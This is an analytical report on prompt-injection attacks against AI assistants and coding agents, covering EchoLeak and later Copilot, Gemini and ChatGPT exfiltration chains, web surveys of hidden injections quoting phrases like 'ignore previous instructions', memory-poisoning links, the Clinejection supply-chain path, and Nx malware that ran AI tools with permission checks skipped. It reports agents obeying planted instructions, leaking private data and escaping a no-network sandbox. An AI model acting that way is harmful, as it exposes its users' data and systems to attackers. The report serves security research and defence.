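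Statistical tools can also be wrong about such flaws. EPSS, a widely used forecast of whether attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, still gave EchoLeak a probability of about 7% in November 2026, according to GCVE. That was higher than the probability for roughly 94% of the flaws in the system, even though Microsoft had fixed the only copy of the service a year and a half earlier.

Microsoft now publishes CVE entries for flaws it has fixed on its own servers. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory for a different Copilot flaw, says that customers don't need to do anything and that the entry exists for transparency. Its exploitation field reads "No". This is better than no disclosure, but it is Microsoft's own statement about records that only Microsoft can see.

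### The same path in other assistants

Since Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, researchers have found closely related exploit paths in Google's and OpenAI's assistants, and again in Copilot, which suggests that the problem was not peculiar to Copilot in early 2025.

In January 2026, the company Miggo Security disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini that an attacker could exploit with a calendar invitation. According to The Hacker News, the attacker hid instructions in the invitation's description, where they did nothing until the user asked Gemini about her schedule. Gemini then summarised her private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave her a harmless answer. In many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event. The attack didn't need a link or an image to send data out, so the safeguards that failed in Copilot would not have stopped it even if they had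 worked. SecurityWeek reports Miggo's view that simple pattern-matching defences fail because each instruction was something a user might reasonably ask for.

In 2025 the security company Radware found ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An email with hidden text got the agent to search a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, but Radware then found *ZombieAgent*, which got around this restriction. According to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, the attacker supplied a set of complete addresses, one for each letter or digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by visiting them one at a time, without having to alter any of them.

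Radware (2026) also found that an attacker could plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, where they took effect every time the victim used it, and could spread the attack to the victim's contacts. Greshake and colleagues had shown both on their mock assistant in 2023. The ChatGPT attack ran on OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company would have had no trace of it in its own computer or network logs, whereas in EchoLeak the employee's browser made the first request.

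Copilot had two more disclosures in 2026. Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack by the security company Varonis that needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* explains that Copilot could treat text in the link as an instruction, search the user's data and put the results into outgoing requests. This path differs slightly from EchoLeak's because the instructions arrived in the link and the victim had to click on it.

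The other disclosure came from the EchoLeak team itself, which had since moved to Cato Networks when that company bought Aim Security. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published three new zero-click chains on 3 December. The team used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, and the emails again got past Microsoft's injection defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists the three ways out:

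- Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it.
- Copilot created a document containing such an address, and Microsoft's background software opened the address while processing the file.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to an outside server, although the environment in which it ran was supposed to have no access to the network.

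The first flaw is nearly the same as EchoLeak, but with Bing in place of Teams. The second could send data even after the conversation had ended, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, more than a year after the EchoLeak fix.

### Was anyone attacked?

None of these disclosures documents a victim, but the statements behind that conclusion vary in strength.

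| Attack | Made public | Fixed | Published statement on exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | May 2025 | Microsoft says there was none |
| Gemini calendar flaw | January 2026 | Before publication | The Hacker News mentions neither exploitation nor a check for it |
| ZombieAgent | January 2026 | December 2025 | Radware documents no case |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | By 4 June 2026 | Microsoft says there was none |
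| ReLeak | December 2026 | September to November 2026 | Cato knows of no affected customers |

In every case, the vendor fixed the flaw before the public heard about it, so the problem with EchoLeak's evidence applies to all five. Infosecurity Magazine found that the CVE entries for two of the three ReLeak flaws were still only reserved numbers without any details, so the public had even less information about those two at first.

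OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, is probably wrong to state that thefts of data "had already occurred" before the patch. The entry is labelled "AI generated", and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view. Radware's announcement describes no theft. It quotes one of the company's vice presidents, who says that attackers "are already exploiting" the blind spot that agents create, but this statement is about agents in general, and the announcement's legal notice classifies it as forward-looking. If the OECD entry is wrong, an incident count based on the monitor would include a laboratory demonstration as a crime.

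Headlines can mislead in the same way. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" to steal data from victims, but Cato's researchers built the attacks.

### Caught in time, or never closed?

One can read EchoLeak as a success. Researchers reported a severe flaw privately to Microsoft, which fixed it for every customer before publication could alert criminals. The same then happened with the other four. Fixes also seem to make some attacks harder to carry out. After OpenAI's first fix, an attacker had to extract data one character at a time, which is slow for a contract but fast enough for a password.

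On the day of the disclosure, the software developer Simon Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products". Willison (2025) blames what he calls the *lethal trifecta*, the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and some way to send data out. Any system with all three is at risk, and patching one link filter leaves all three in place. Several design rules for agents are based on removing one of them, which breaks the attack path.

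The two readings are compatible, since one is about a particular flaw and the other about the products that contain it, but they lead to different expectations. If EchoLeak was an isolated flaw, a careful vendor should have been able to close off the path in Copilot within a year or so. ReLeak is strong evidence against the isolated-flaw reading, because the same researchers went back to Copilot and found three new ways to get data out, one of them almost identical to the old one. Infosecurity Magazine quotes them as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products and has an interest in saying so, but Microsoft did have to patch all three.

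Still, the number of disclosures is a poor measure of how fast the problem is growing. Security companies look for these chains because finding one brings publicity, and journalists sometimes group together flaws that have little in common. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents four attacks from July 2026 as sharing one flaw. In one, a malicious browser extension faked a user's click to make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read private emails and documents. The software did not check whether the click was real, which is an ordinary flaw and not prompt injection.

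It is also unclear how much effort it took to find the later attacks. Cato's use of AI agents suggests that the search is becoming easier to automate, and criminals can automate it too. For now, there is much better evidence that this path keeps reopening than there is about whether anyone other than researchers has used it.

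## Hidden instructions on public web pages

When attackers hide instructions on a public web page, hoping that someone's AI assistant will read them, researchers can find the instructions too. This makes these attacks easier to investigate than EchoLeak, because only Microsoft's own records could show whether anyone used EchoLeak before the fix. In the first months of 2026, several teams published what they had found on public pages.

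Teams searching public web pages found thousands of hidden instructions. Most seem to come from site owners who were joking, objecting to AI companies taking their work, or advertising themselves. A few are attempts at fraud, but none of the teams documented a victim.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The search covered about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet.

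The researchers first collected phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and generated variants by swapping in similar words. They searched for the resulting 3,963 phrases and found 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. They then checked whether each text was written for a machine or only discussed prompt injection, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

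Khodayari and colleagues describe this step as manual validation of all matches, but they accepted every match in an HTTP header without further review. This shortcut is reasonable because headers are technical information that a server sends ahead of the page, and the phrases would not ordinarily appear there. But it covers 7,887 of the confirmed injections, just over half. Two reviewers split the remaining matches, labelled similar ones as a group, and cross-checked samples of 200.

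The researchers call the practice "widespread". In the archive, however, they found it on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. (The Censys and Shodan results don't measure how common it is, because the team searched those services directly for the phrases.) An assistant that opened pages at random would rarely encounter an injection, but real assistants don't browse at random, and the rate was higher on some kinds of site, including job listings and shopping.

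Many of the injections have nearly the same wording. The team sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of cases. The most common one, a command to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

Repeated templates do not necessarily mean that attackers share a toolkit, and Khodayari and colleagues found no sign of coordination. Five of the ten most common templates appear on only one or two hosts each, so a single operator can make a template common by putting the same line on every page. Another template appears on 1,018 hosts, almost always once per host, but that may be one operator's standard configuration rather than a thousand separate decisions.

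About 70% of the injections are in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as headers, code comments and metadata for search engines. Site owners also hid many of the others, for example by matching the text colour to the background. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, about a third of the 4,608 injections had disappeared, and only 236 were visible in ordinary page elements.

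Hiding the text can be harmless, since a message meant only for machines would puzzle human visitors. It can also keep the message from reaching the model. A program that passes only a page's readable text to the model would discard the headers, and about half of these injections with them.

Site operators introduced about 80% of the injections, while comments and other posts by users account for only 1.4%. So in this data, strangers rarely plant instructions on a site that the victim already trusts, although the archive contains little social media, where users write most of the content. The injections also tend to stay up. About two thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection at that time.

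### What a keyword search misses

A keyword search finds only the phrases it was given. An attacker can evade it by replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, encoding the text, splitting it between several page elements, writing it in another language or avoiding the familiar phrases. The EchoLeak email read like a request to a colleague and never mentioned AI, so this search would probably have missed it. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound.

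Searching for well-known phrases affects what kind of injection the researchers find as well as how many. A careful attacker has good reason to avoid phrases that any filter can block, so the search mostly finds injections by people who are careless or don't mind being found. According to the researchers, 99% of the confirmed injections contain an instruction to drop the model's current task, which is unsurprising because many of the search phrases were commands to do that.

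The same problem weakens the result of Google's own search of Common Crawl, published in April 2026, which found little sophistication. Google also started by searching for well-known phrases, then used Gemini to check whether the suspicious text fitted the rest of the page, and had people review the results. The first step would have missed a clever injection that contained none of the phrases.

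However, 15,387 is a lower bound on injections of all kinds. Much of what the search found was not meant to hurt anyone, so the number of malicious injections on the same pages could be far smaller.

### Instructions in links and error messages

An injection can also be placed in a link that opens an AI assistant with a prompt already written. The SearchLeak attack on Copilot began this way. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting such links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A customer who clicks the button gets a summary, but the prompt also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may still favour the company weeks later.

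Microsoft examined links in email traffic for 60 days and identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in industries that included health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. They didn't need any expertise, because a free code package and several website plugins produce the buttons. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

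This trick puts the instruction in the user's own message, whereas ordinary indirect injection puts it in content that the assistant reads. A defence that gives the user's words more authority than a web page's could therefore make this attack more effective. Searching for override phrases would probably miss these prompts too, since asking an assistant to remember something doesn't require it to ignore anything.

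Microsoft counted prompts but doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its account of a finance chief who signs a costly contract on a manipulated assistant's advice is invented. The report is good evidence that businesses are trying to influence assistants' memories, but weak evidence that they are succeeding.

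In December 2026, a developer found instructions in another place that web crawlers don't search: the output of Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. His AI agent was using the tool, which manages rented computing services through typed commands. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some ordinary queries began to return error messages written for the agent. The messages contained requests for information the queries didn't need: the computer's login name and public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools.

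Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it was responsible. It said that frequent calls from an AI agent had triggered a security measure meant to separate suspicious automated traffic from normal use. It promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. This doesn't fully explain why the developer got the same message after a single request, as long as the request carried the official tool's exact identifier. His earlier hour of heavier use may have marked his set-up. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

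The developer sent no data. The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had complied, and the company hasn't said whether it received anything. Even so, the evidence of who sent this injection is better than for almost any web page, because the sender admitted it. The message also came from a service that the user had chosen to connect to his agent, so a rule that allows an agent to read only trusted sources would not have stopped it.

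### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections on web pages work by asking 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing a different injection. They gave every model each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. An injection succeeded if the model followed it instead of the request for a summary.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
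|---|---|---|
| Plain text, without the page's code | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The often-quoted maximum of 8% is the share of injections that small models (up to 8 billion parameters) followed when reading plain text. The other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% in that format. According to the researchers, a page's code and structure contain clues that a passage was hidden. Stripping the page down to plain text removes those clues, so the hidden line looks like any other sentence.

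Failed runs complicate the comparison, because HTML code and raw responses can be too long for some models to process, and a model that gives no answer can't follow an injection. Without the failed runs, the rate rises to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, still well below the rate for plain text. The snapshots are better evidence that structure helps, because few of those runs failed.

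The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The three small models accounted for 50 of these. The two closed-source models, one of them GPT-5.4, followed it in 5 of 800 trials. They also pointed out the injection most often, in a quarter of their runs. In six trials, however, a model recognised the instruction and obeyed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

The models had no access to email or money, and most of the injections weren't trying to get either. An injection that makes a model write its summary in German, for example, is only a nuisance. The rates are therefore a poor guide to tailored attacks on agents with tools, which red-team competitions measure more directly.

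### Pranks, protection, promotion and fraud

The injections on the web fall roughly into four groups by motive:

| Motive | Typical request | Related count by Khodayari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prank | Print the word "cabbage" five million times | No separate count |
| Protection of content | Don't train on this page, or reveal that you are a bot | 4,093 to protect data and 3,096 to identify bots |
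| Promotion | Recommend this business, or give this job candidate full marks | 1,521 |
| Fraud or theft | Send money to this account, or reveal a secret key | 13 attempts to extract data |

One injection can have several motives, so the counts overlap. Motives are also hard to infer from a line of text. The largest group in the data contains 8,469 requests for useless output, such as random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues classify these as offensive, but a website owner may want to spoil data that an AI company is taking without permission. One of their examples looks more like a protest than an attack, because the request for random numbers is followed by a statement that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property.

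Security companies tend to choose the more alarming reading of an injection. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten that the company Forcepoint found on live sites. One is a request for a secret API key, which Sewani classifies as attempted theft, but the same text includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle. Another is a notice that the copyright owner has forbidden any response, followed by a request for a poem about corn instead. Sewani calls this a denial-of-service attack, but it seems more likely to be the work of a blogger who dislikes scrapers.

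A third is labeled "AI funnies" in the page's code. Sewani suspects the label is a disguise, but it could be accurate.

Sewani also thinks that identical wording on several sites suggests "organized tooling", but people could have copied it from each other, as they often do with jokes and protests. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the post with Google's report and notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

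Google reports a similar mixture. Some website authors used injections to give AI summaries useful context, which Google considers benign. One tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google found few attempts to steal data on public pages. It also didn't see significant use there of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, although attackers could have copied them and they contain recognisable wording.

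That may be changing. Google's detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But Google published only the percentage, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Common Crawl's monthly editions also vary between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. The rise is worth watching, but the period is too short and the figures are too vague to extrapolate from.

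### A scam page for an AI reviewer

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the clearest attempt at fraud. A page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The seller hid messages in the page's code for an AI system that checks advertisements. In them, the seller claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement and told the system to approve it.

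The seller tried to give the same command 24 times on one page. Some of the text had a font size of zero, some was encoded, and some repeated the command in languages including French, Chinese and Hebrew. The code labels the attempts by layer and method, which suggests that the seller was working through a list of known techniques in the hope that one would get past the filters.

Unit 42 identified 22 techniques across all its detections, and it uses this page to illustrate most of them. Most of the other injections were much simpler, so the variety of techniques in circulation is not a measure of how many skilled attackers there are. Unit 42 classified the method of persuasion as social engineering, such as a false claim of authority, in 85% of cases. The most common way to deliver an injection was to leave it visible on the page.

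The page is good evidence that a scammer tried prompt injection against AI ad review, but nobody has shown that it got a scam approved. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an ad checker in use. Its report doesn't name an advertising platform that received the page or show that any AI reviewer read it. The report's text therefore doesn't support its heading, which calls the page the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review.

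Unit 42 bases its severity ratings on the intended action, not on whether the attack could work. It gives its highest rating, "critical", to a line in a page's code instructing the AI to delete its database. Data destruction makes up 14.2% of the intentions that Unit 42 recorded, but Google examined a similar command to delete a user's files and thought it unlikely to succeed.

The different teams' findings also can't simply be added up, because some of them overlap. Unit 42 and Sewani both list the same website, which contains instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. The cabbage instruction appears in both Unit 42's report and Khodayari and colleagues' data.

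### When a low success rate pays

A request for $5,000 in the code of an obscure website can be profitable even if it rarely works, because it costs almost nothing to make. Suppose AI agents open the page 100,000 times in a year, and one visit in 500 comes from an agent whose user lets it make payments without asking. The fraudster then has 200 chances. If the agent makes the payment in 1% of those visits, he receives two payments, or $10,000. If the website costs him $100 a year, he would break even on average with a success rate of only one in 10,000.

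These numbers are invented, and the 1% success rate may not apply to every injection. Khodayari and colleagues averaged results across 100 different injections. A few may work on some models nearly every time while most never work. In that case, a fraudster who publishes one untested line will probably earn nothing. But he can test a hundred versions on publicly available models and publish the one that works best, which makes the low average less reassuring.

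The result depends just as much on how many agents can pay. If only one visit in 100,000 comes from such an agent, the fraudster gets one chance, worth $50 on average at the same 1%, and loses money. This may partly explain why researchers find so much promotion and so little successful fraud. A company that wants recommendations can benefit from any assistant that recommends products, but a thief needs an agent with access to money or secrets.

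Google expects more attacks as agents become able to do more and as attackers use AI to reduce their costs. An agent's developer can't do much about attackers' use of AI, but has a good deal of control over what the agent can do. If the agent must ask its user before every payment, and the user reads what she is approving, the fraudster's 200 chances fall to almost none, even if the model is easily fooled.

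## Cline: a coding agent in a software build pipeline

In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant, set up an agent to sort the bug reports on the project's page at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Anyone with a GitHub account can write one. Unlike the models that Khodayari and colleagues tested, the agent could run commands.

On 1 January 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan privately told Cline that a stranger could use the agent to steal the credentials for publishing Cline. He got no useful reply and published the flaw on 9 February under the name "Clinejection". On 17 February, someone used one of those credentials to release an unauthorised version of Cline.

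### From a bug report to the publishing credentials

Whenever someone opened a bug report, an automated job started Anthropic's model Claude and pasted the report's title into its prompt. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes a title stating that Claude had to install a helper program before continuing. When Khan tested this in his own copy of the project, Claude installed the program every time.

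The model was Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant in the Gray Swan competition. Khan doesn't report how many attempts he made, but his results don't necessarily contradict the competition's. At Cline, the attack didn't have to stay hidden from a user, the title was part of the developers' own prompt, and installing a program is normal on a build machine.

The helper program could contain a script that ran automatically on installation, before Claude could inspect it. This gave the attacker control of a build machine, but the job couldn't change Cline's code, and the only valuable secret the attacker could reach directly was Cline's key for using Claude.

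The attacker could get further through the cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages for later jobs to reuse. The bug-report job shared its cache with a job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine packages, then replace them with altered ones. This kind of attack was much harder before November 2025, when GitHub began discarding old files as soon as a cache was too full instead of once a day.

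The nightly job would then load the altered packages and run the attacker's code, which could access the publishing credentials. These credentials also worked for normal releases. Two stores for editor extensions tie a credential to the publisher, and npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, ties it to the package. Cline used the same publisher and npm package for its nightly and normal releases.

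| Link in the path | Does it need a model? |
|---|---|
| Any GitHub user can start a job that has access to a command line | No |
| Claude takes a bug report's title as an instruction | Yes |
| A downloaded package runs its own script on installation | No |
| The script replaces files that another job will use | No |
| The nightly job loads those files while it holds publishing credentials | No |
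| The nightly credentials also work for normal releases | No |

Only one step of the attack needed a model, but that step gave the attacker a way in. Rizwan (2026), in the maintainers' *Post-mortem*, compares Cline's set-up to "giving every GitHub user shell access", which means letting them all run commands on the machine. The ordinary flaws then turned the theft of one API key into a possible attack on every Cline user.

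### Forty-seven days

| Date | Event | Days from the private report |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent | 11 before |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately | 0 |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes | 39 |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials | 40 |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials | 41 |
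| 17 February | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 | 47 |

Cline was wrong on 11 February because it had deleted the wrong npm token while replacing its credentials, leaving the exposed one active. The unauthorised release came out at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. It affected only Cline's command-line program, not its editor extensions, which have many more users. The release's only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, about eight hours later.

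Neither Khan nor Rizwan gives a download count. The often-repeated figure of about 4,000 comes from the security company StepSecurity, whose monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes, according to Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026). The headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which comes from another blog, equates downloads with machines. But one machine can download a package several times, as can automated builds and security scanners, so the number of affected developers may be much lower.

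Rizwan considers OpenClaw harmless, but Likhith calls it dangerous to install secretly because it can run commands and read files with the user's permissions. Plate (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, rates the overall impact as low. That seems right for this release, but whoever held the token could just as easily have added a program that steals passwords.

### How firmly the evidence connects the release to the flaw

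Whoever published version 2.3.0 had a valid Cline token, but it is less certain how they got it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have stolen it through the agent, but he doesn't cite a log that shows the theft. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method.

There is good circumstantial evidence, however. Khan found that several nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way characteristic of Cacheract, a cache-tampering tool he had published. This suggests that someone had got into the cache, but it doesn't show how they did it.

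Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found a likely first step of the attack in a public archive of GitHub activity. On 28 January, an account called "glthub-actions", with a lower-case L in place of the first "i", opened a bug report with a prompt injection in its title. Five minutes later, the account closed the report and retitled it "user error". The injection used the same invented package name as tests that Khan had begun on 2 January in his own copy of the project. Khan confirmed that this copy had been public until recently.

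The injection, the tampered cache, the claim to have the credentials and the release happened in the order that Khan's path would require. The anonymous sender was also right that the npm token still worked. The sender claimed to have the credential for OpenVSX, one of the extension stores, as well, but Rizwan says that Cline had already replaced it. The account's scripts disappeared before Bargury could recover them, and nobody has publicly shown that the token left the build machine or that one person was responsible for every step. The release very probably resulted from the disclosed flaw, but this is not proven.

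Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter who wanted to demonstrate the flaw. The added program was harmless, and a day earlier the same account had attacked a test project, run by the software company New Relic, that invited such attempts. But Cline had not invited any attacks, and the release went to people who had not agreed to a test. The attack therefore counts as observed exploitation, even if the attacker meant no harm.

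The attacker apparently used prompt injection as just another way to get a build machine to run a command. They had previously targeted New Relic by putting a command in the name of a branch (a separate line of work on the code), where an ordinary script would run it. At Cline, they put an instruction in a title for a model to follow.

Cline removed the agent on the day Khan published the flaw, so the flaw no longer existed eight days later, on 17 February, when Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited it. If the token came from this path, the attacker almost certainly stole it before Khan's post. The eight days show how long Cline left a stolen token active after publication, rather than how quickly an attacker learned from the post.

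### Amazon Q: a prompt as the payload

Two earlier attacks on developers' tools also involved AI, but in neither case did the attackers get in through a model.

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant. On 13 July 2025, a hacker added unauthorised code to its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Amazon released the altered extension four days later as version 1.84.0. The extension had nearly a million installs, according to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025).

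The added code contained a prompt telling an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon Web Services, attributes the incident to a GitHub token in the build system with excessive permissions. That was an ordinary security failure, and the agent was meant to cause the damage later, on the user's computer.

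According to AWS, a syntax error stopped the code from running. Toulas mentions reports that it did run but did no harm. The hacker told 404 Media that the code was defective on purpose, and SC Media reports that the hacker wanted to see whether Amazon would publicly admit to poor security. 404 Media published *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* on the morning of 23 July, and AWS published its bulletin that evening. Kevin McLaughlin, a journalist at The Information, thinks Amazon failed the hacker's test.

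### Nx: AI tools that search for secrets

Nx is a set of tools for building software, with several million downloads a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, and these remained available for about four hours.

The attackers got in by a route similar to the one at Cline, but it didn't involve a model. Nx had an automated job that checked the titles of proposed code changes. According to the project's advisory, reproduced by CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, the job inserted each title into a command. If the title contained a command, the machine ran that too. The attackers used this to start the project's publishing job with altered instructions, and that job sent them the npm token.

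At both Nx and Cline, a title written by a stranger led to the theft of a publishing token. The title went into a command at Nx and into a model's prompt at Cline, a difference that matters most for the repair. A developer can keep a title out of a command by passing it to the script as a separate value, but can't do the same for a model's prompt. Cline removed its agent and says that any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no command line.

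The attack used AI tools only after someone had installed a malicious Nx package. The package copied passwords, tokens and other secrets with ordinary code. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the victim's computer, started them with settings meant to skip the usual permission requests, and asked them to list files that might contain something valuable.

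The AI step delivered data in fewer than a quarter of cases. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that about half the victims had at least one of the tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default restriction to a working folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files. The attackers kept rewriting the prompt during the attack, and a version that described the tool as an authorised security tester led to refusals.

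The attack exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users. In its sample, Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets among the 20,000 files that the AI tools helped select, whereas the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private code repositories public. The malware had collected those tokens without using AI, so the attack would have been almost as damaging without it. Newer AI tools might search better or refuse more often.

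AI may also have helped to create the flaw. *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, a personal blog post, points out that the change that added the faulty job was labelled "Generated with Claude Code". Even if AI wrote the change, the Nx team reviewed and accepted it.

| Case | How the attacker got in | What AI did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A build token with too many permissions | Nothing, though a planted prompt told it to delete data | None, according to Amazon |
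| Nx, August 2025 | A title that a script ran as a command | Searched victims' computers, mostly without success | Secrets of more than 1,700 users exposed |
| Cline, February 2026 | Very probably a title that a model followed | Gave the attacker access to the build system | Unwanted installations of OpenClaw |

Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* groups Amazon Q and Nx together as attacks whose code contained prompts for AI on the victim's machine. Cline belongs in a different group because the victim's AI agent was the weakness. A count of "AI supply-chain attacks" that included all three would exaggerate how often attackers get in through a model.

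### Did publication help the attacker?

Khan published full details of the Cline flaw before it was fixed, when the product had millions of users. He advised them to switch off automatic updates until Cline had fixed it. He had already submitted a report, sent three emails and messaged Cline's chief executive, but had received only a ticket number. Cline later called its response time "unacceptable". Aim Labs waited about five months before publishing EchoLeak, but Microsoft was working on a fix during that time.

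According to Bargury's dates, someone had already used the technique 12 days before the blog post appeared, so the post is largely not to blame. The dates do support criticizing Khan for testing the attack in public. His test copy probably gave the attacker a ready-made injection, and keeping it private would have been safer. The attacker might have managed without it, since anyone could read Cline's settings and the company Aikido Security had already described the same kind of mistake.

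Even though the test copy was public, Cline had 27 days between the private report and the injection of 28 January to close this path by removing the agent. The removal took only half an hour once Cline decided to do it, so ignoring the report seems to be the larger failure. Publication may still have prompted the token's holder to act before the token stopped working, since the anonymous message reached Khan the following day, but this is only a guess.

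Nx is a better example for critics of early publication, because the theft came after a public post about the flaw. On 21 August 2025, about six hours after the project added its faulty job, someone pointed out the flaw on X. *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft* (Gooding, 2025) identifies that person as Khan. Nx's advisory doesn't mention an earlier private report. The attackers stole the token three days after the post. Gooding argues that the post put pressure on Nx to fix the flaw but also gave attackers a head start, because it explained how to use the flaw to steal a token. Nobody has shown that the attackers read the post, and they could have found the flaw in the public code.

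Nx removed the faulty job from its main branch within half an hour of noticing the post, but overlooked older branches that still contained it. The attackers apparently used one of them. Nx cleaned up its old branches after the attack, but GitHub Security Lab (2025) found two that still had the flaw. By then the flaw was less dangerous, because publishing a package required a second login step.

Both projects could also have made a stolen token less useful. They have since replaced long-lived npm tokens with short-lived credentials tied to a particular build. The fake releases also lacked *provenance*, a signed record of which build produced a package. Its absence helped Nx and StepSecurity recognise them, but npm still lets people install packages without provenance, as Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*.

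Cline had relied on npm's management page to confirm that the old tokens were gone. The page showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one. Cline now requires staff to check the old credential directly after replacing it, for example by testing that it no longer works.

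## OpenClaw: tools, add-ons and exposed control panels

OpenClaw, the program that the unauthorised Cline release installed, is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers. They write to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or another chat service, and it can read their files, send messages for them and run commands. It used to be called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and some records about it still use the name Clawdbot. In January and February 2026, researchers published several ways to take it over, and criminals put malware on its marketplace for add-ons.

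OpenClaw combines nearly every deployment surface. It reads messages and web pages that strangers can write. Users extend it with *skills*, packages of instructions and code from a marketplace named ClawHub. Its *gateway*, which passes messages between the chat services and the agent, has a control panel that opens in a browser. The main surface it lacks is training data, because it relies on models that other developers have trained.

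Someone who controls OpenClaw can tell it to run a command, whereas the attackers in EchoLeak controlled what Copilot wrote but still had to find a way to get the data out.

### Four cases, all of them exercises

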